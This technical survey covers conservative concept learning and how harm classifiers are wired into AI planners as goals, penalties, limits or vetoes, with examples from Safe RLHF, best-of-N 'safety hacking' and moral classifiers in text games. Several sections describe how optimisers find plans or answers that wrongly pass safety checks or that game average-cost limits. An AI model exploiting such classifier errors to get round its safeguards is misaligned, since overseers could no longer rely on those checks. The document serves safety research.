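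1. Predict the next case, as a probability distribution $p_{\text{test}}$.
2. When a case $x$ arrives, compare its probability under the two distributions.
3. Use the classifier's answer with probability

$$\pi(x)=\min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise ask a person, at a cost of $k$.

The number $d$ sets how much risk the designers will take. Whatever the costs turn out to be, the expected cost of relying on the classifier is at most $d$, because $p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)$ never exceeds $d\,p_{\text{train}}(x)$:

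$$\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\pi(x)\,c(x)\;\leq\; d\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,c(x)\;\leq\; d.$$

No other rule with this guarantee uses the classifier more often.

Suppose that 99% of the parcel company's training photographs show porches and 1% show lobbies. The company expands into a city and expects 40% of tomorrow's deliveries to go to lobbies. In the worst case, the classifier is perfect on porches and every lobby costs 100, which averages 1 over the training photographs. Without the rule, tomorrow's expected cost per delivery is 0.4 × 100 = 40. With $d = 2$, the classifier handles every porch but only 2 × 0.01 / 0.4 = 5% of lobbies, so the expected cost falls to 2. If asking a person costs 10, the 38% of deliveries referred to a person add 3.8, for a total of 5.8. The company can reduce this total by lowering $d$ to about 0.61, the lowest value at which the classifier still judges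 every porch. The classifier then judges 1.5% of lobbies, and the worst-case total is about 4.5.

When there are many cases to judge, the rule replaces $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ with the expected number of times $x$ comes up, so a common but unfamiliar case gets referred more often. This version assumes losses simply add up and earlier decisions don't affect later cases, which is doubtful for an AI acting in the world.

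The rule also needs an accurate forecast and a sensible way of describing cases. If every photograph carries a date, tomorrow's photographs are all impossible under the training distribution, so the system rejects them all. Plans have the same problem, since any plan described in enough detail is new. Somebody has to choose which details to ignore, and an optimiser can change those details without triggering the test.

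### Detecting categories that nobody labelled

In *open-category detection*, a system has to notice cases that belong to none of the categories in its training data. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, give the example of a classifier for freshwater insects that meets a new species. They start with a clean set of known species and an unlabelled set in which a fraction $\alpha$ are "aliens". An anomaly detector scores how odd each insect looks. If $F_0$, $F_m$ and $F_a$ are the proportions of known, mixed and alien insects that score below a given value, then

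$$F_a=\frac{F_m-(1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}.$$

This lets the scientists estimate how aliens score without identifying any, and set the alarm threshold so that only, say, 5% of aliens score below it. The method works even with a poor anomaly detector, though a poor one will raise more false alarms. It also works if the scientists know only an upper limit on $\alpha$, provided that aliens tend to look odder than known insects.

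The guarantee needs a lot of data when aliens are rare. Suppose the alarm is set with the aim of catching 95% of aliens. By the paper's formula, being 95% sure of catching at least 90% then takes about 315,000 insects in each set if a tenth of the mixed set are aliens, and about 35 million if a hundredth are. In simulations with no more than 10,000 cases per set, detection often fell short of the target when aliens were rare or the sets were small. The proof also assumes future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. This is reasonable for insects in a river, but an optimiser searching for something the detector misses would break the assumption.

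*Ambiguity detection* means checking whether the training data determine how to classify a new case. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The training photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A method called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and gives an answer only when they all imply the same one. For an American tank in sunshine, "tank type" and "brightness" would imply different answers, so the system would ask a person. The method needs to ask only a limited number of times and can avoid critical errors altogether, but only if one of its hypotheses is correct. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, which did not include neural networks.

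A blog proposal, *Open-Category Classification*, would train a classifier to be cautious by penalising it for the share of all possible inputs that it places in any known class. A reader worked out that this penalty has to be added to the penalty for errors. If the two were multiplied, the classifier could get a perfect score by calling everything unknown. For a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, designers could calculate the share exactly. For a neural network that classifies images, they would have to estimate it, perhaps in a compressed representation of the images. An earlier draft, *Ambiguity Detection*, raised the concern that this might assume that unseen images resemble seen ones, which the method was meant to avoid assuming. The later version left out this concern and reported no experiments showing that the idea works.

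### Any model or every model

A designer with several models of a concept can accept whatever any of them accepts (the union) or only what all of them accept (the intersection). Suppose there are three models with independent errors, and each wrongly accepts 5% of the cases it should reject and wrongly rejects 10% of those it should accept.

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
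| One model alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any of the three accepts | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| All three accept | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

The union suits a concept that decides who is protected, as in Armstrong's rule for "human" in *models as definitions*, while the intersection suits one that decides what an AI may do. Taylor and her co-authors suggest something close to the intersection when they propose defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive cases. A constraint such as "do nothing that harms a human" needs both, so that anything any one model classifies as human counts as human, and an action is allowed only if every model classifies it as harmless.

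Armstrong's rule becomes risky if the AI is rewarded for producing humans or making them happy. It can then look for whatever takes the fewest resources to produce and still counts as human under at least one of the models. Armstrong saw serious trouble only if a model defined humans in an actively harmful way, but a strong optimiser could waste nearly all its resources on these minimal "humans".

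The figures for the intersection are also too favourable. Models trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes, and requiring all three to agree doesn't exclude a mistake that all three make.

### Applicants who study for the test

People respond to a boundary once they know where it is. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, examined what happens when they respond by really improving. Suppose a job takes 60 points of skill, applicants can gain up to 10 points by studying, and the employer must publish a cutoff without knowing the true requirement. If the cutoff is 55, everyone who starts between 45 and 59 can get in without being able to do the job. If it is 65, anyone who starts at 55 or above can study until they reach 65, which qualifies them for the job, and everyone below 55 is rightly rejected. The employer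 then makes no errors, although some qualified applicants do unnecessary work, which the analysis does not count as an error. Sharma and Sun summarise the case of a high cutoff as "It's fine!", which holds in this example for cutoffs up to 70.

They also proved which families of rules an employer can learn from, whatever improvements are possible. The family must have finite "VC dimension", a standard measure of complexity. And whenever the data include at least one unqualified person, there must be a single smallest rule that fits the data, meaning that every other fitting rule also accepts all the cases it accepts. The employer then publishes that rule. Without a smallest rule, any rule the employer publishes accepts some case that another fitting rule rejects. A rejected applicant might move to exactly that case, and the employer can't tell from the data whether accepting it is a mistake.

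Even a bare list of examples can work here. An employer could accept only applicants whose features exactly match those of a qualified person in the data. This rule accepts no unqualified applicants, and it rejects few qualified ones if nearly all of them can improve enough to match someone on the list. It needs close to the fewest examples of any method, and its errors can only fall as people become able to improve further.

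The result changes if applicants cheat. Let $f^*$ be the true standard, $h$ the published rule, $x$ an applicant's original features and $x'$ the features that the employer sees. If applicants really improve, an error occurs when $h(x')\neq f^*(x')$, but if they cheat, it occurs when $h(x')\neq f^*(x)$, because their true features are still $x$. If applicants can fake 10 points, a cutoff of 65 lets in people whose real skill is 55. If they can fake anything, no method works unless nearly everyone deserves the same answer.

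An AI that revises its plan until a concept model approves it is like the student if the model judges what the plan would do, because the revised plan really is different, but like the cheat if it can change how the plan looks to the model without changing the effects. Sharma and Sun assume that people who could move to several accepted cases will choose a wrongly accepted one, which is also a sensible assumption about an optimiser. But their main results also need correct labels and a true standard that belongs to the family of rules, and nobody can guarantee either for "harm".

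### Loopholes in the caution itself

If designers rely on conservatism to contain a powerful optimiser, the optimiser could exploit any loopholes in the definition of "conservative". Arbital grants that the idea may be simple enough to have none. But even a narrow concept might include a few dangerous cases, and a search for its most extreme member could find them. Training on examples that fooled the classifier is only a partial solution. As Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016, neural networks trained on such examples could still be fooled by others, and people may find it hard to label the strange cases correctly.

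Arbital suggests treating a case as unusual if it is the only conservative one with some special property that the search selects for. For example, a burrito might pass every test and still count as unusual because it is the only passing burrito that maximises the AI's score. However, every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so the rule could exclude everything.

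Another argument is that a procedure guaranteed to be cautious and able to generalise even a little would be implausibly powerful. Suppose an "automated ontology identifier" could find a human concept inside a predictive model using only easy cases that people have labelled. It must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must correctly answer yes to at least one case outside the easy set. The designers could then add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the procedure again. Each round is free of false acceptances, so the union of all the rounds is too. As long as the designers can keep finding predictors that compute something useful, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

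That would include cases that people don't yet understand. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its mirror image. Its organs are in perfect order, but it can no longer digest any food on Earth and will starve. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To know that "healthy" no longer applies to the dog while "diamond" still applies to the stone, a system has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the labels don't contain that information. The argument's proponents suspect no such procedure can exist, though they couldn't prove it.

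Critics replied that repeating a procedure can't create information that the first labels lacked. Real systems also can't be certain of their answers. If each new label is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the chance that a hundred of them are all right is 37%. The rounds might also add only trivial cases, such as familiar essays with extra blank spaces at the end. The most useful reply for a designer was that the system can leave strange cases marked "ambiguous". An AI guarding a diamond needs only one plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe, and doesn't have to decide whether a diamond taken apart and reassembled is still the same one. The argument therefore counts much more against a cautious concept that extends itself indefinitely than against one that people extend a few cases at a time.

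### Keeping the world as it is

A rule that excludes the unfamiliar also excludes improvements, such as the new freedoms in Armstrong's example. He also noticed that a narrow model of humans doesn't protect the people it classifies as human. Some people alive today have had lobotomies, so an AI could lobotomise everyone and the model would still classify them as human. To prevent this, the rule would also have to make the AI preserve the present range of minds and cultures, which would make the world even more rigid.

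In *models as definitions*, Armstrong added that it might be safer to let the features on his list of permitted changes vary only within limits. He thought that removing all sadness, though it might be good, could go wrong in many more ways than making sadness somewhat less likely. Alternatively, the people the AI already recognises could decide which changes count, for instance by accepting an enhanced person as a moral agent, but the AI might then manipulate them or show them something that only looks like an enhanced person.

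How much this matters depends on what the boundary governs. If an AI runs a society and has to keep everyone inside a model fitted to the present, it could freeze that society permanently. A delivery planner that refers each new kind of doorstep to staff only slows deliveries, and the company can add lobbies to its definition of a safe place to leave a parcel once someone has checked a few.

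## Connecting the model to the objective: goal, penalty, limit or veto

Once the parcel company has a model of a safe place, it has to decide how its planning software uses the model's estimates. The software could aim only for safety, trade safety against deliveries, rule out plans above some level of harm, or plan freely while a separate check stops unsafe drops. The same model, with the same errors, leads to very different deliveries under these four rules.

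### Four connections

Let $r(x)$ be the reward for a plan $x$, and $\hat c(x)$ the harm that the concept model estimates for it. If the concept is the *goal*, the planner optimises the model's score and nothing else:

$$\min_x\;\hat c(x).$$

For a concept that people want more of, such as "a satisfied customer", the planner would maximise the score instead. With a *penalty*, estimated harm has a price $w$, which the designer sets:

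$$\max_x\; r(x)-w\,\hat c(x).$$

With a *limit*, harm has no price, but plans above a threshold $d$ don't qualify:

$$\max_x\; r(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(x)\leq d.$$

A *veto* applies the same test at run time. The planner proposes an action $a$, and a separate check blocks it if $\hat c(a)>d$.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a learned score as the goal for a car in a racing game. They trained a simulator on recordings of earlier drives. A person drove in it for a few minutes, then compared pairs of clips and could add that one was worse because it was unsafe. Giving this reason made the preference count for more, for instance by raising the better clip's label from 0.75 to 1. They trained a reward model on these labels, and the planner chose the driving that the model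 scored highest. The safety reasons could make the driving safer, though sometimes performance fell. Because the planner maximises only this score, it also tends to favour driving that the model overrates.

### Five ways to empty a van

Suppose the company's software is choosing between five plans. The reward is the number of parcels delivered per hour, and harm is the chance of losing or damaging a parcel. The last column shows how often the company's most careful drivers would choose each plan.

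| Plan | Reward | Estimated harm | True harm | Probability under trusted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take every parcel back to the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: hand parcels only to people who answer the door | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| C: use sheltered porches as well | 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| D: put parcels in recycling bins on collection day | 20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| E: throw parcels over hedges | 30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

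The model's harm estimates are roughly right for every plan except D. Its estimate for D is wrong because it had no data on rubbish collection. A planner that minimises estimated harm chooses A, which delivers no parcels and therefore loses none.

The planner chooses E when the penalty weight is below about 11, D from there up to 400, and A above 400. It never chooses B or C. D appears better than C on both reward and harm. Choosing D 40% of the time and A the rest would give the same average estimated harm as B, 0.02, but an average reward of 8 instead of 5. Any weight high enough to make A score better than D therefore also makes A score better than B.

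A limit of 0.10 excludes only E, so the planner chooses D and destroys nearly every parcel. With a limit of 0.04 it chooses B, which is the sensible result, but only because the model's estimate of D's harm is above that limit. If the estimate had been 0.01, every limit that allowed B would also have allowed D.

A veto that lets the planner try again produces the same plan as the limit. At a threshold of 0.10, the check blocks E and the planner proposes D next. At 0.04, it blocks E, D and C before allowing B. If the driver has to return to the depot after one refusal, the result is A, at least until the planner learns to propose D first. An advantage of a veto is that the check evaluates the action in its actual circumstances, such as on the day the bins go out.

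### What reward does with a wrong approval

Under a goal, the optimiser gains from every increase in the concept score, so it looks for extreme cases such as Arbital's molecule-sized smiley faces. A limit removes this incentive, because a plan with an estimated harm of 0.01 is no better than one at 0.04 if both are within the limit. But optimising for reward still favours plans that the model wrongly accepts. Safe deliveries take time, so a plan that skips the precautions and still passes the test will often have the highest reward.

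The software is more likely to choose D when it searches more plans. Suppose it samples $N$ plans from the careful drivers' habits, discards those above the limit of 0.10, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It chooses D whenever D is in the sample, which happens with probability $1-0.9991^N$. That is about 0.1% for one plan, 9% for a hundred, 59% for a thousand and 99% for five thousand, even though the model's errors are the same in each case.

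Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analysed this procedure for language models, which often generate several answers, filter them with a safety model and return the one that a reward model scores highest. They call it *safety hacking* when the returned answer passes the filter but is really unsafe. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is unsafe, passes the filter, and scores higher than any safe answer that passes. The chance of safety hacking is then at least

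$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

In the van example, $p$ is 0.0009. However small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are, a wide enough search will find the errors that remain. The outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring accepted answers tend to be safe or unsafe.

In a simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for unsafe outputs as for safe ones. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, and the true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. Safety hacking did not rise like this when the output was chosen at random from the accepted candidates.

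The effect was much smaller in real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial requests, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to decide which of the accepted answers were unsafe. With a reward model called Beaver, safety hacking rose from 9.1% for one answer to 13.4% for 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, using the same answers and filter. With either reward model, no safe answer passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe answers passed, in which Beaver ranked an unsafe answer first 11.7% of the time and Skywork 5.3%. A designer should therefore test a filter together with the reward it will restrain.

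Keeping the selection close to the ordinary mix of accepted answers gives a bound that doesn't grow with $N$, but it can't remove the unsafe answers already in that mix. The proofs also assume independent samples. An agent that revises its plan after each rejection could find the filter's errors faster, though the experiments did not test this.

### Enforcing a limit with a moving penalty

A filter can simply discard plans above the limit. Training is harder to constrain, because it gradually adjusts the system's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. The usual solution is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

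$$\min_{\lambda\geq 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\lambda\left(\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[\hat c(x)]-d\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}$ is an average over the plans it chooses. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The system tries some plans, and the concept model estimates their average harm $\bar c$.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated harm.
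3. It then replaces $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\lambda+\eta(\bar c-d)\}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and starts again.

The multiplier rises while estimated harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Designers therefore choose the limit, which they may have some basis for, and training determines how heavily to penalise harm.

Suppose the van example has a limit of 0.04 and a step size of 100, and the planner always switches at once to the plan that is currently best. It starts with $\lambda=0$ and chooses E, whose estimated harm is 0.91 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 91. Plan D is now best, and it is only 0.01 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 a round and reaches 400 after another 309 rounds. At 400, A scores as well as D. One round of A lowers $\lambda$ by 4, four rounds of D raise it back to 400, and the cycle repeats.

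The planner spends 80% of its time on D and 20% on A, and never chooses B. Its average estimated harm is exactly 0.04, which satisfies the limit as written, but its average true harm is 0.72. With a limit of 0.10, the best policy on average would even throw parcels over hedges about once in eighteen rounds, using up the allowance left by D.

The trouble is that this method limits the average, while the company wanted a limit on every plan. One remedy is to charge only for harm above the limit:

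$$r(x)-w\max\{0,\hat c(x)-d\}.$$

With $d=0.04$ and any fixed weight above 1,500, the planner chooses B. However, such a steep penalty can make training difficult, and it still relies on the model's estimate for D.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of this method is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. A single reward then has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, so Dai, Pan and colleagues separated the two in *Safe RLHF* (2023).

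Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asked for advice on becoming a serial killer, a full answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

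The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels together trained a cost model, whose output is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The labels are needed because a threshold requires a fixed zero, which rankings alone can't provide. Training reduced harm much less when the team instead used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

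Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every answer. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced that limit with a multiplier. The planner that alternates between D and A exploits this relaxation. A language model could likewise offset an occasional very harmful answer with many very harmless ones.

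They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training requests. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test requests harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful. In the later rounds the cost model was only about 85% accurate at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, so a mediocre concept model was enough for a large improvement. Fresh labels in every round probably helped, because they covered the kinds of answers the previous round had made common.

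The team also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Low weights (0.01 and 0.5) and high ones (5 and above) improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the moving multiplier. This is limited evidence against fixed weights, because for a limit on average cost, some fixed weight normally gives the same best policy as the limit, and that weight may have been between the ones they tried. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

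The Beaver reward model in the safety hacking experiment came from this project. It was deliberately trained on data that rewarded helpfulness regardless of harm, which may be why it ranked so many unsafe answers first. Separating helpfulness from harm makes each easier to label, but it leaves the cost model as the only protection against unsafe answers.

### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

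Later work keeps the structure of Safe RLHF and changes its parts. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C(\theta_k)$ is the current average cost relative to the limit. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, and a moving average of the cost model's outputs supplies $J_C$, so one unlucky batch has little effect. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost when it generates answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and adds probabilistic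 guarantees.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, use no cost model. They first train one language model purely for reward, directly on people's comparisons. Next, they train the final model on comparisons of harm, using the first model for information about reward and a multiplier to adjust the balance between reward and harm. They prove that this method has the same optimal policies as constrained RLHF with separate reward and cost models. They also bound how far the result can exceed the limit on harm, given the amount of preference data and the errors in learning from it.

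The usual theory assumes that every answer has a single harm score and that people's choices between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores. Wei and colleagues also give a version without this assumption, which limits the probability that people would judge an answer more harmful than another. Both versions avoid training and storing another model, but they leave designers with no separate concept model to inspect, attack or reuse as a veto.

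A multiplier can also fail because of how the training algorithm processes rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, samples several answers to the same request and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's spread. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) showed that if designers add up the reward and the penalties before this division, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weight of the reward and the other penalties. Designers can avoid this by standardising the reward and each unweighted penalty separately, then combining them using the multipliers.

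They tested this on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, with a three-billion-parameter model. The limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99% of scenes. The table shows scores on the real test scenes, where 1 is perfect.

| Training | No at-fault collisions | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
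| Imitation of human drivers only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Reward of zero after any breach | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed weights, the car made faster progress but left the road more often than before this training. Compared with a multiplier, a reward of zero for any breach gives the system little information about which of two bad plans was closer to acceptable. The multipliers gave the best overall score in the table, though the car still missed the 99% target for avoiding collisions and for staying on the road. On harder synthetic scenes, those two scores fell to 0.853 and 0.830. The benchmark uses a program to check these rules, so errors in a learned concept model did not cause the shortfall.

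In a small grid world, the same team set limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running down the battery. The multipliers adapted until the agent's violations rose towards 1%. This follows from the mathematics, because harm below the limit carries no penalty, so the limit works as an allowance. Designers should therefore choose a threshold that they would accept the system reaching.

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and including correctness among the limits. Their seven-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of answers right in 257 tokens on average. A method without learned multipliers traded accuracy for brevity, getting 76.8% right in 127 tokens.

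A learned penalty may also capture preferences that nobody meant to include. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied preferences from people who want different things but agree about safety. In one simulation, everyone wanted a runner to avoid forbidden areas, but most of the data came from people who wanted it to stand still and the rest from people who wanted it to run. The resulting reward model gave higher scores to safe behaviour, but also to standing still. Adding its score to the reward for a new task can therefore obstruct the task, and the result depended heavily on how much weight the score received. Lin and Brown instead learned a set of skills from the preferences and let a planner combine them to maximise the task reward alone. This substantially reduced safety violations without a penalty, though the planner can only do what the skills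 allow.

### Moral classifiers in text games

Text adventures give a cleaner comparison of penalties and bans, because researchers can label harm in the game itself. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues spent six months marking morally relevant events in the source code of 25 games from the 1980s. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

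The agent estimates a value for each possible action and learns to prefer those that lead to points. A language model trained on everyday moral judgements scored each action, phrased as a short sentence such as "I" followed by the action. If the score passed a threshold, the software subtracted 10 from the action's value, which in practice banned it. In another version, the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each action the model classified as immoral. The researchers also ran both versions with a perfect classifier that used their own labels. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of its harmful acts in an episode, with each act rated from 1 to 3.

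| Restraint | Immorality with the learned classifier | Immorality with a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on reward | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Near-ban on actions | 1.90 | 0.13 |

Without restraint, the harm score was 3.13. The near-ban reduced it by 39% with the learned classifier and by 96% with the perfect one. The choice of connection made a large difference with the perfect classifier but mattered much less with the learned one, because the learned classifier's mistakes caused most of the remaining harm. It was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions, and its input included the action but not the consequences. Using the learned classifier's output directly, without a threshold, gave a worse harm score of 2.42 and slowed the agent down.

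Hendrycks and colleagues found that the near-ban barely reduced performance. The agent completed 3.64% of a game with it and 3.68% without it. Such a weak player had few chances to discover that it could exploit the classifier's mistakes to score higher, so the result is weak evidence about a stronger optimiser.

Pan and colleagues followed in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. They trained an agent with an "artificial conscience", again by lowering the value of actions that a classifier considered harmful. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared it with a method that needs no retraining. Their method mixes the trained agent's probabilities for each action with those from a moral classifier:

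$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha P_{\text{classifier}}(a).$$

The tests used ten games. Points are given as a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Mixture, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 |
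| Classifier alone, $\alpha=1$ | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues present their method as better aligned, but the older conscience seems to offer the better trade-off, since it removed most of the extra violations and kept 93% of the points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixture, which targeted one kind of harm at a time, while the table averages over all of them. On deception, for example, the even mixture scored 79 and the conscience 98. But a mixture can't rule out any action. At $\alpha=0.5$, an action to which the classifier gives zero probability keeps half the probability the agent gave it.

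Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games. A constraint on killing alone would therefore push the agent towards lying. Reversing the sign of the classifier undid much of the conscience's training, so anyone who can change that setting can remove the restraint.

The newest experiment in these games adjusts the penalty during play. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how useful each option was, while five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty $\Delta(a)$ adds up how far these five ratings differ from their ratings of the safest available option. The system chooses the option with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda_t\Delta(a)$, and after each step updates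 the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ measures the avoidable violations in the last action, and $\alpha$ is the violation rate the designers will tolerate. The rule resembles the Lagrangian update, but it responds to violations as they happen, without retraining. If a harmless fallback always exists and the overseers rate every other option differently from it, the average violation rate can exceed $\alpha$ only by an amount that shrinks over time. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

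Over 100 steps of the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the unrestrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, which is no real difference in reward given the variation between runs. Lowering the target to 10% reduced the violation rate to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0, and a target of 5% reduced them to 6.2% and 39.5. Always taking the safest option earned 35.0.

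The guarantee covers only the violations that the system detects. In this experiment, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked for violations, so any harm they missed would have counted as good behaviour and lowered the penalty. A violation must also occur before the rule can correct for being too lenient. Overman and Bayati accept that the rule is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation may be unacceptable.

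## Estimating how far the model's errors reach behaviour

The parcel company's model estimates harm to within 0.01 on 99.91% of the plans that its careful drivers choose. A planner that uses only recycling bins still loses or ruins 90% of the parcels, because its plan is among the other 0.09%. An accuracy score is an average over one set of cases, and a new policy changes how often each case comes up. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar problem in language model training, where reward models that scored higher on RewardBench2, a standard accuracy test, tended to produce smaller improvements.

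Before relying on its model, the company therefore needs to know how much harm the model's errors could hide once the planner's behaviour changes.

### Carrying an error over to new behaviour

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of plan $x$ under the old behaviour, on which the company checked its model, and $q(x)$ its probability under the new behaviour. As before, $c(x)$ is the true harm and $\hat c(x)$ the estimate. The company wants to limit the average of $c-\hat c$ under $q$, but it has only measured errors under $p$. It can multiply and divide by $\sqrt{p(x)}$ and then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares:

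$$\sum_x q\,(c-\hat c)=\sum_x \frac{q}{\sqrt p}\cdot\sqrt p\,(c-\hat c)\;\leq\;\sqrt{\sum_x\frac{q^2}{p}}\;\sqrt{\sum_x p\,(c-\hat c)^2}.$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the old cases, $\epsilon$. The factor before it equals $\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\|p)}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far $q$ departs from $p$ that is zero when they are the same. So

$$\text{true harm}-\text{estimated harm}\;\leq\;\epsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\|p)}.$$

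Suppose the error is 0.05, and the new policy always chooses a plan that the old one chose 1% of the time. The divergence is then 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and the bound is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The real gap is this large if the model is wrong by 0.5 on that one plan and right about everything else, since its error on the old cases is then √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves the same bound for the reward models used in RLHF. It also shows that the amplification factor, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in the requests people send and one for the change in the answers the system gives. If these are 2 and 5, errors can grow up to tenfold. The parcel company could reduce the first factor by labelling doorsteps in the new city, and the second by labelling drops that the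 new planner proposes.

The bound is infinite if the new policy does anything the old one never did. It also depends on the error relative to true harm. Tang and colleagues note that people's comparisons between answers usually don't reveal this error, but the parcel company can measure it by following up a random sample of parcels.

### A limit on every algorithm

A cleverer way of using the model can't remove the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied algorithms that can draw answers from a language model, see how probable each one was, and score them with a reward model whose root-mean-square error is $\epsilon$. They measured *regret*, the amount of true reward an algorithm loses compared with some better policy. For any such algorithm, and any value of $1+\chi^2$ from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a true reward and a reward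 model for which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here the divergence is between the better policy and the language model's ordinary behaviour. With the numbers above, the regret is at least 0.125, even though the reward model's error on ordinary answers is only 0.05. The regret can be this large because the scores can omit information that matters. For example, two rare kinds of doorstep, one safe and one unsafe, could get the same score from the company's classifier, and an algorithm that uses only the scores couldn't distinguish them.

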